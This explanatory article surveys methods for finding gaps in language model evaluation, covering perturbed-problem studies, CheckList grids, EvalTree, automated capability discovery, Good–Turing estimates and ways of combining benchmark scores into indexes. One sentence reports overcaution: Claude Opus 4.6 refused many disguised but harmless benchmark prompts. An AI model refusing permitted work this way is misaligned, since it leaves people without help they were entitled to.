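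To study such guesses, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects to logic puzzles.

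People generalised in fairly predictable ways. A small language model trained on these examples scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would change someone's mind, where guessing would score 0.5. It predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. Real models' performance often didn't match the way people generalised. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly answered a question about which players had swapped positions in a football team, then failed an almost identical one.

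Vafa and colleagues also measured how well people's expectations fitted eight models. GPT-4 fitted best for a user who would trust a model once they were 50% sure of it, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but worst for a user who required 99%, scoring 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the eight models' scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the researchers used a program's estimates of what people would believe.

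An exam that works for people can also mislead when it is given to a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person would, it may still pass the same exam.

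The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. They misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

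This is good evidence that a test of definitions overstates how well these models could use a concept. It is weaker evidence that their misunderstandings were unlike people's, because the researchers supported that claim with selected examples and did not give the whole set of tasks to a human group. Many students can also define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date. The finding is still a reason to give the office assistant expense claims to judge, as well as asking it what the expenses policy says.

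### Easy problems with the details changed

People also assume that someone who can solve a problem can solve it again with different numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested this with a puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too.

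GPT-4 answered four versions of the question, which differed only in the numbers, 60 times each. It was nearly always right on one version and nearly always wrong on another. It had no trouble when asked for the total number of girls in the same families, which is the same number. The failures therefore didn't come from an inability to read the numbers or add one.

Some later models, trained to reason at length, failed on a version about friends instead of siblings while doing well on competition mathematics:

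| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Puzzle about friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The last three models are within four points of each other on AIME but more than 50 points apart on the easy puzzle. If the battery had included only the hard tests, the three models would have looked nearly equal.

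Adding the puzzle to the tests might not close the gap for long. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on the original puzzle, its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect, but it still failed on a close variant. A tester who used only the published version would have concluded that the model had the ability.

A drop in score on changed problems isn't always a failure of reasoning, though. In the GSM-Symbolic study, researchers wrote 50 new versions of each of 100 grade-school problems, saw scores fall across 25 models, and took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained the change in about half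 of the eight. Chance can't explain the swings on the Alice puzzle, but Nezhurina and colleagues used only a few closely related puzzles and acknowledge that they need more variety.

The kind of change made to a question matters as well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 grade-school problems in seven ways, producing 4,473 tests. The stronger of the four models coped well with rewording, typing errors and new layouts. But all four did badly when the prompt included conflicting instructions, or when the question assumed something impossible and the right response was to point that out. A company that tested its assistant only on reworded questions would have found it robust and missed both weaknesses.

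The models Golsefid tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and leading models released in 2026 hold up much better when only the form of a problem changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from two years of the AIME in 13 ways, for example by spelling each word backwards or alternating the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo each disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly because it refused many of the disguised prompts, so its low score isn't evidence that it is weak at mathematics.

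### Writing off a useful model

A gap can also make a model look worse than it is when people see one striking failure and none of the ordinary successes. In early 2026, someone on the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, many of them about what language models can't do.

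*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each asks for a plan or calculation that makes no sense, such as how to carry water in a slotted spoon or fuel an electric car at a petrol station, and includes distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time.

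Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it, so these percentages don't mean that Opus 4.7 gets nearly half of everyday questions wrong. They say the benchmark exposes weaknesses but doesn't estimate how common those weaknesses are. For example, a model that answers 99% of 10,000 everyday questions correctly would score zero on a benchmark made up of the 100 it got wrong.

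The models also mostly had the knowledge they needed. Most of the failures disappeared when the models were asked about the impossible part separately from the task. A short addition to the prompt also closed much of the gap. A company that rejected Opus 4.7 over this benchmark might have given up a good assistant that only needed another sentence in its instructions.

Failing a trick question should therefore change a tester's mind much less than failing a plain one. In the earlier calculation, failing an easy counting question cut the estimate that a model was robust from 60% to 9%, because robust models almost never fail it. Suppose instead that robust models fail a trick question 45% of the time and brittle ones 60%. A failure then lowers the estimate only to about 53%. If people react more strongly to wrong answers than to right ones, as Vafa and colleagues predict, they are likely to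 worry too much about a failed trick question.

Comparisons with people can also exaggerate such failures. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 questions about everyday situations, many of them tricks. When Claude Fable had the top model score, 81.9%, its makers reported that ordinary people still beat every model, with 83.7%. But the human score came from nine people who answered 25 questions each, which gives a margin of error of about five points, so their lead could easily have been luck. The website Tabbit lists newer scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

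The newest models may also fail in less obvious ways. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI was still uneven, but that the unevenness was harder to describe because it no longer came from simple errors. But models still make simple errors, as the 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam shows.

The company should still look for the version of the car-wash question that its own customers might ask. For example, if a court requires the original signed contract, an assistant that compares the cost of a courier with the speed of email makes much the same mistake, because email can't deliver the original.

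## How can gaps be found before release?

Nobody knew that chatbots failed the car-wash question until someone thought to ask it. A company that relies on its testers to come up with such questions one at a time will miss many gaps, so researchers have developed more systematic methods. Some organise the testers' ideas or search existing benchmarks. Others use a language model to invent tests, or estimate how much is still missing.

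### A grid of abilities and test types

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposes CheckList, a grid modelled on how software engineers test programs without looking inside them. Its rows are abilities that a language task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple questions about one behaviour. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and checks that the answer moves the right way. The company with the office assistant might fill in three rows for temporal reasoning:

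| Facet | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Ana's meeting is at 9:30 and Ben's is at 10:15. Whose is first? (Ana's) | Mention Ben's meeting first. The answer is still Ana's. | Ask whose is last. The answer becomes Ben's. |
| Duration | A call starts at 14:40 and lasts 35 minutes. When does it end? (15:15) | Write "thirty-five minutes". The answer is still 15:15. | Make the call ten minutes longer. It now ends at 15:25. |
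| Past midnight | A guard's shift starts at 23:00 and lasts 8 hours. When does it end? (07:00) | Change the guard to a nurse. The answer is still 07:00. | Start the shift an hour earlier. It now ends at 06:00. |

The testers supply the abilities and the questions, and get back a failure rate for each cell. An empty cell is a visible gap. For the second and third columns, the testers don't need to know the right answers. For example, they can take 1,000 real requests from a trial, change the names and count how often the answer changes. But a model that answers "noon" to everything passes every invariance test, so invariance tests are not enough on their own.

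In 2020 the grid revealed failures that benchmarks had missed. Two models, BERT and RoBERTa, had scored above human accuracy at judging whether two questions mean the same thing. But when one question asked about doing something before a certain time and the other about doing it after, BERT failed 98% of the tests and RoBERTa failed 34%.

Those models are long obsolete, but the researchers also ran a user study that remains more relevant because it was about the testers. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to find faults in a version of BERT. Six got no guidance, six got the list of abilities, and six got both the list and templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills in.

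| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

For these testers, knowing what to test mattered more than having many examples. The list alone more than doubled the number of bugs they found. Adding templates gave them about 40 times as many examples per test, but they found less than one extra bug each on average. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

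The grid also helped experts. A Microsoft team spent five hours using it on a commercial product that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team had already tested the product extensively but still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

However, a grid can't show which abilities were left out of its rows. Ribeiro and colleagues offer their ten abilities only as a starting point, and the Microsoft team added others, such as handling texts of different lengths. The abilities also don't need equal numbers of tests. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) recommends checking a set of benchmarks for missing and repeated abilities, and aiming for coverage that suits the purpose.

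### Searching existing benchmarks

Testers can save work by reusing good items from existing benchmarks, but a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding relevant items. A tester describes a use in plain words, such as "moving meetings between time zones", and the tool returns the closest matches among 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites.

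The tool first has a language model write three sample questions for the described use, because a description rarely looks like a test question. It converts these questions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds the benchmark items with the most similar embeddings. A language model then removes items that are clearly off topic. The whole search takes about five seconds.

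To check the results, ten practitioners made 4,260 judgements across 71 uses, scoring each item 1 if it was relevant, 0.5 if partly relevant and 0 if irrelevant. The average was 0.96 for subjects such as law, 0.80 for broad skills and 0.74 for specific applications. These averages are inflated because, for these three groups, people checked only the ten uses that an automatic judge had scored highest. The average was 0.70 for new uses that practitioners had suggested. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the human score was 0.58 and the automatic judge's was 0.88, so testers should read the items themselves.

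The researchers then looked for untested facets by changing one detail of a request at a time. When they searched for items about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. The figures were 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction. No people checked these ratings, and the percentages cover only the search results, so they don't show how many relevant items exist. But a simple keyword search showed the same pattern, so a company whose programmers use Go has good reason to distrust a general "coding" score.

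Testers can also use the tool to check whether benchmarks for the same use agree. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on a dedicated benchmark and again on the items their search had found. The rankings matched well for some uses and partly reversed for others. On Hinduism, the models that did best on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom when they had to complete a passage. Items for the same use can also differ in content. Under "solving puzzles", one source had a question about coloured objects in a row, and another had a request for help with a crossword.

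If a search finds nothing, the benchmarks may lack suitable items or the tool may have missed them. The tool also covers only uses that somebody thinks to search for, and the items it searches are public, so models may have trained on them.

### A tree built from test items

A company that has already run a benchmark can look for weak spots in the results. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by sorting the benchmark's items into a tree. A language model writes a short description of the ability each item requires, leaving out the item's details. A program turns the descriptions into embeddings and repeatedly splits them into groups of similar ones until each item has its own branch. A language model then names every branch by summarising the smaller branches below it.

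The program then counts the model's right and wrong answers on each branch. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% on items about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that needed trigonometry. EvalTree reports a branch as weak only if accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold on that branch and on every sufficiently large branch directly beneath it. So if a model is poor at abstract algebra but good at simple sums, the report should name abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

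Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses to check such a report against, so the researchers simulated results for imaginary models with ten planted weaknesses. EvalTree generally recovered these better than two other methods. But it doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests. If 200 branches were exactly at the threshold and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten would look weak by chance. Testers should write new items for a branch that looks weak before they believe the result.

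A weak result on a branch can also come from a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and people had voted for models that complied over models that refused.

Other researchers have changed what goes into the tree. *CRAFT* (2026) starts from the criteria for marking answers, since one prompt can test several skills. It arranges 20,443 pairs of prompts and criteria in six levels. A broad branch might cover reasoning about regulations, and a narrower branch within it might cover cross-border tax rules. *TIDE* (2026), a newer method, uses EvalTree as one of its baselines.

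A tree of this kind has no branch for an ability that the benchmark leaves out entirely. A branch with few items is still a useful warning, for example if only four of the company's 1,000 items concern shifts past midnight. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for missing abilities by comparing benchmarks with concepts found in a model's internal activity, which goes beyond behavioural testing.

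### One model that examines another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use a language model, which they call the scientist, to invent the tests. In each round, the scientist sees a sample of the tasks it has already created and proposes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to mark the answers. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, the model under test tries the task several times, and the system records a capability if the model consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

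GPT-4o, acting as both examiner and subject, produced 1,330 tasks in 5,000 rounds, at about ten cents a task. The tasks fell into 25 groups, from puzzles to legal texts. People judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic marks mostly agreed with people's marks, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the automatic marking was slightly lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

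Two of the examples the researchers highlight are also doubtful. In one, GPT-4o was asked what object has certain front, side and top views, and the researchers call its answer, a square pyramid, surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Read literally, though, the views show an object seven units tall from the front and five from the side, which can't exist. In the other, GPT-4o was told to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". The researchers count leaving "Dog" in place as a failure, but a case-sensitive program would also have left it. A company should have someone read surprising results before acting on them.

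The search also hadn't finished, since about 20% of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet examined GPT-4o instead, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including stranger ones such as inventing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. The list of discovered abilities therefore depends on the examiner as well as the subject, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several examiners.

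Later methods choose more carefully what to test next. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses the scores so far to predict scores on untested abilities, and uses the uncertainty of those predictions to help pick the next ability to test. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its budget between looking for new areas of failure and trying variations on failures it has already found.

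An examiner can only test a model on the tasks it generates, and when a model examines itself, the tasks it fails to propose may be ones it would also fail to solve. The process also doesn't ensure that the tasks reflect what customers want. The office company could give the examiner real requests from its trial as a starting point.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

None of these methods can tell the company how much it has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (2018) applied their statistics to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The basic tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

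chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Species that turned up only once could easily have gone unseen, so a large number of them suggests that there are many more.

Suppose the company collects 1,000 requests during its trial and sorts them into 90 types. Thirty types appear once and 12 appear twice. The chance that the next request is of a new type is about 30/1,000, or 3%. Chao's estimate, from ecology, is that at least 30² / (2 × 12), or about 38, types remain unseen. The trial probably missed many types, but together they make up only about 3% of requests.

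If the company tests all 90 types and the model succeeds on 95% of those requests, its overall success rate should be between about 92% and 95%, by the formula in the previous section. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if testing has revealed no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one, because an error would count as a new species.

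The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found that with very fine distinctions, nearly every observation was its own type, and the estimated chance of seeing a new one stayed close to 100%. The company would get the same result if it treated "move my 3 pm call" and "move my 4 pm call" as different types. Ideally, two requests should share a type if a model that can handle one can also handle the other, but testers can't always tell when this is true. For example, few would have guessed that GPT-4 could count mangoes better than airedales.

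One example per type is also weak evidence, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of examples per type and estimates how much of a system's use falls in types with fewer.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used species estimates to gauge how much models know. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then estimated how many theorems the model would have named in total after 100 times as many additional questions. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

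Some of the estimates can't be right, because for three of the nine models the estimate for a subset was larger than the estimate for the whole set. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimated total was 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds, including theorems. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same problem, as did Mistral 7B with diseases. Extrapolating this far is risky, and a model that can name a theorem may still be unable to use it.

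The company's trial raises fewer statistical problems because the company only needs to predict the next request. But if it recalculates the estimate every day and stops when the result looks good, luck will make the estimate too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an estimate that stays valid however often testers check it. The requests must also resemble those that will arrive after release. If only office staff take part in the trial, the 3% leaves out what pupils will ask. The figure also doesn't show what the missing requests are.

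### A full grid can still miss faults

Programmers have long measured test coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, asked whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random sets from the tests for five large Java programs. They then made thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each set detected.

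When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test sets, coverage and fault detection were strongly correlated, at about 0.8 to 0.95. But larger sets naturally cover more code and detect more faults. Among sets of the same size, the correlations were mostly low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates and times, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter definitions of coverage made little difference. They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage doesn't show that tests are good and shouldn't be a target.

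A question can fill a cell in the temporal grid without revealing a weakness, just as a software test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Suppose the model gets 10% of shifts past midnight wrong. The cell counts as covered whether it holds one question or 30, but one question has a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, while 30 independent questions have a 96% chance.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) argues against comparing random test sets of the same size. Developers add a test to cover something, not to reach a set number of tests, so coverage and size grow together. Holding one fixed will make the other look less important than it is.

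Chen and colleagues also point out that correlations can't get as high when a study records only whether a set of tests found a particular fault. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault, so a random tenth of the tests found it 91% of the time. Even a perfect relationship would then give a correlation of only about 0.56. This matters less for the 2014 study, which measured the share of faults detected. The objection about size is stronger and is a good reason not to dismiss coverage, but a full grid still doesn't prove that the tests are good.

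Recent studies of tests written by language models are also mixed:

- *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found correlations below 0.5 between coverage and the detection of real bugs across all the sets of tests, but moderate to strong ones when it compared the averages of different models.
- In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly all the tests covered close to 100% of the lines, and the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only 0.11. When coverage is this high everywhere, it can't separate good tests from bad ones.
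- *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measured how much of the written instructions the tests covered, instead of the code. This predicted fault detection even after allowing for the number of tests. In one comparison with sets of three tests, full coverage raised the chance of detection by seven to nine percentage points, but larger sets showed no such gain because they already found most faults.

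Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest measuring how many planted faults the tests detect, and the company could try this on its assistant. It could secretly instruct one copy of the model to undercount shifts that run past midnight by an hour and another to treat every month as having 30 days, then run all the tests on each. If the first copy scores as well as the original on the questions about shifts past midnight, those questions need replacing.

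## Should the results be one number or a profile?

If the planted fault works, the copy that miscounts shifts past midnight gets all 30 questions about them wrong. In a battery of 1,000 questions, that lowers the total by at most three points. Someone who saw the total fall from 95% to 92% could not tell from that alone that the assistant could no longer schedule night staff. The company could instead publish a capability profile, which gives a separate score for each of the twelve categories. But twelve scores are harder to take in than one, and they often leave it unclear which of two models is better.

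### What one number is good for

A merged score lets people compare models that were given different tests, and follow progress after old tests stop being useful. It is also steadier than a score from a single benchmark, because the quirks of the separate tests partly cancel out.

A single number also predicts a fair amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models one capability number, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This is a generous test, because the number was calculated from those same scores. A harder test was to predict the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

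A single number is a much poorer guide to a model's performance on a particular task than to its benchmark scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a single dimension explained 67.1% of the variance in benchmark scores but only 32.0% at the level of individual tasks. Part of that drop is probably noise, since one task is a less reliable measurement than a whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures everything a model can do. They chose one because it was the simplest thing to try.

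### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a refined version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The central formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. It is the formula from educational testing again, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last row applies the formula to a much stronger model.

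| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

Models can be compared even if they did not all take the same tests. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took 2 and 3, their shared benchmark makes it possible to place their other scores on a common scale. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

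The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 11 November 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later, according to Hong.

A model with a high ECI may not be good at everything the name suggests. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to produce a separate cybersecurity score.

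### Weights that people choose

Artificial Analysis takes a more familiar route and calculates a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index:

| Category | Tests and their share of the total |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) 15%; AutomationBench-AA 5%; GDP.pdf (long documents) 5% |
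| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%; Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%; hard part of CritPt v2 10% |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, of which 5% is for avoiding invented answers; HLE-Diamond 10% |

Giving each of the four categories a quarter of the total is a judgement, like the equal weights that Hendrycks and colleagues gave their ten abilities. None of the four categories is a kind of reasoning. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions labelled "reasoning" and 500 labelled "knowledge", so the questions labelled "reasoning" account for about 5% of the total.

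The weights can change a model's total a lot. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which gives a total of 26.0. The company with the office assistant might reasonably give knowledge work 70% and the other categories 10% each, which would raise the total to 34.8. Artificial Analysis accepts that different buyers need different weights, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

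Claude Fable 5.2 leads the main index with 65. But O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is too slow for a pupil with a fractions question. Readers also can't measure progress by comparing this 65 with the 60 that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5 in June, because the 60 came from version 4.1 of the index.

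### When strength pays for weakness

The main argument against an average is that high scores on some abilities can offset a serious weakness in another. Suppose a model scores 95% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. The table compares it with a model that scores 80% on all ten, using four ways of combining the scores.

| Rule | Nine at 95%, one at 10% | Ten at 80% | Nine at 95%, one at 20% |
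| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 86.5% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Geometric mean | 75.8% | 80% | 81.3% |
| Harmonic mean | 51.4% | 80% | 69.1% |
| Minimum | 10% | 80% | 20% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root: (0.95⁹ × 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 0.76. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score, so a very low score lowers the result even more. Only the arithmetic mean ranks the uneven model above the even one. It also gives a developer little reason to fix the weak ability, since raising that score from 10% to 20% adds one point to the mean.

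The right rule depends on how the product uses the abilities. If each request needs just one ability, and a tenth of requests need the weak one, 86.5% of the answers customers receive will be correct. The arithmetic mean then gives the company the figure it wants. It suits a trial release in which a wrong answer wastes a few seconds and a person checks the work.

The geometric mean suits an agent that does whole jobs alone. If a job needs all ten abilities once each, and failures are independent, the uneven model finishes 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or about 6%, of its jobs. The even model finishes 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%. Each model's geometric mean is the tenth root of its figure, so it ranks the models in the same order.

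The lowest score is a suitable summary when the company promises something about each ability. A school that buys a tutor for fractions, grammar and history will not accept 10% on fractions, even if the history score is excellent. For dangerous abilities, the company needs to look at the highest score instead, because a model that could help with one kind of weapon is dangerous even if it can't help with others.

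### A mean that punishes imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because one missing ability can hold back the others. The proposal uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The model with nine scores of 95% and one of 10% would get about 73%.

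Applied to the ten human abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, this lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total of 57 given earlier.)

The objection to averaging is sound, but the 24% is a poor measurement. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because those scores measure something different.

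A profile avoids the choice of formula altogether. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives these ECI scores:

| | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

A firm that wanted a programming assistant and looked only at the general column would have picked the model that was worse at programming. However, the field scores can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming, because Epoch rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

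### Tests as voters

Merging scores also raises a problem that economists have studied in elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others, including HELM, use only the order of the models on each test and rank them by win rate, which is how often a model beats another.

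In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for merging rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. For tests, these are that no single test always decides the result, that a model which wins on every test also wins overall, that the order of two models does not depend on which others take part, and that the rule works for every possible set of rankings. Win rates break the condition about other models. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R, before and after a fourth model, S, joins:

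| Tests | Order before | Order after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie, with ten wins each. After S joins, Q has 19 wins and P has 16, because Q beats S on all nine tests and P beats S on only six. (The paper reports 17 wins for P, but its rankings yield 16.) Q now leads, although the order of P and Q has not changed on any test.

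This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. The paper found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

### Do averages escape the problem?

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages. If P averages 86.5%, its average stays the same when S is added. But an average depends on how widely the scores on each test are spread. Zhang and Hardt measured this effect by replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which pulls every score on that test towards chance without changing the expected order of the models.

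Noise in one test can change which model has the higher average, just as giving that test less weight can. Suppose model X gets 90% on deduction and 60% on temporal reasoning, while Y gets 70% and 75%. X has the higher average, 75% to 72.5%. Now suppose the deduction items have two options each and half of their answer keys become random. X drops to 70% on deduction and Y to 60%. X still does better on deduction, but Y now has the higher average, 67.5% to 65%.

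Zhang and Hardt compared seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use win rates, and added artificial ones for reference. For averages, the correlation between how much the tests disagreed and how far noise could reorder the models was 0.96. For win rates, they added weaker models instead of noise, and the correlation was 0.61. Noise could reverse the order of at most about 11% of the pairs of models on GLUE, an older set of language tasks whose tests mostly agreed, and 54% on the much more varied Open LLM Leaderboard.

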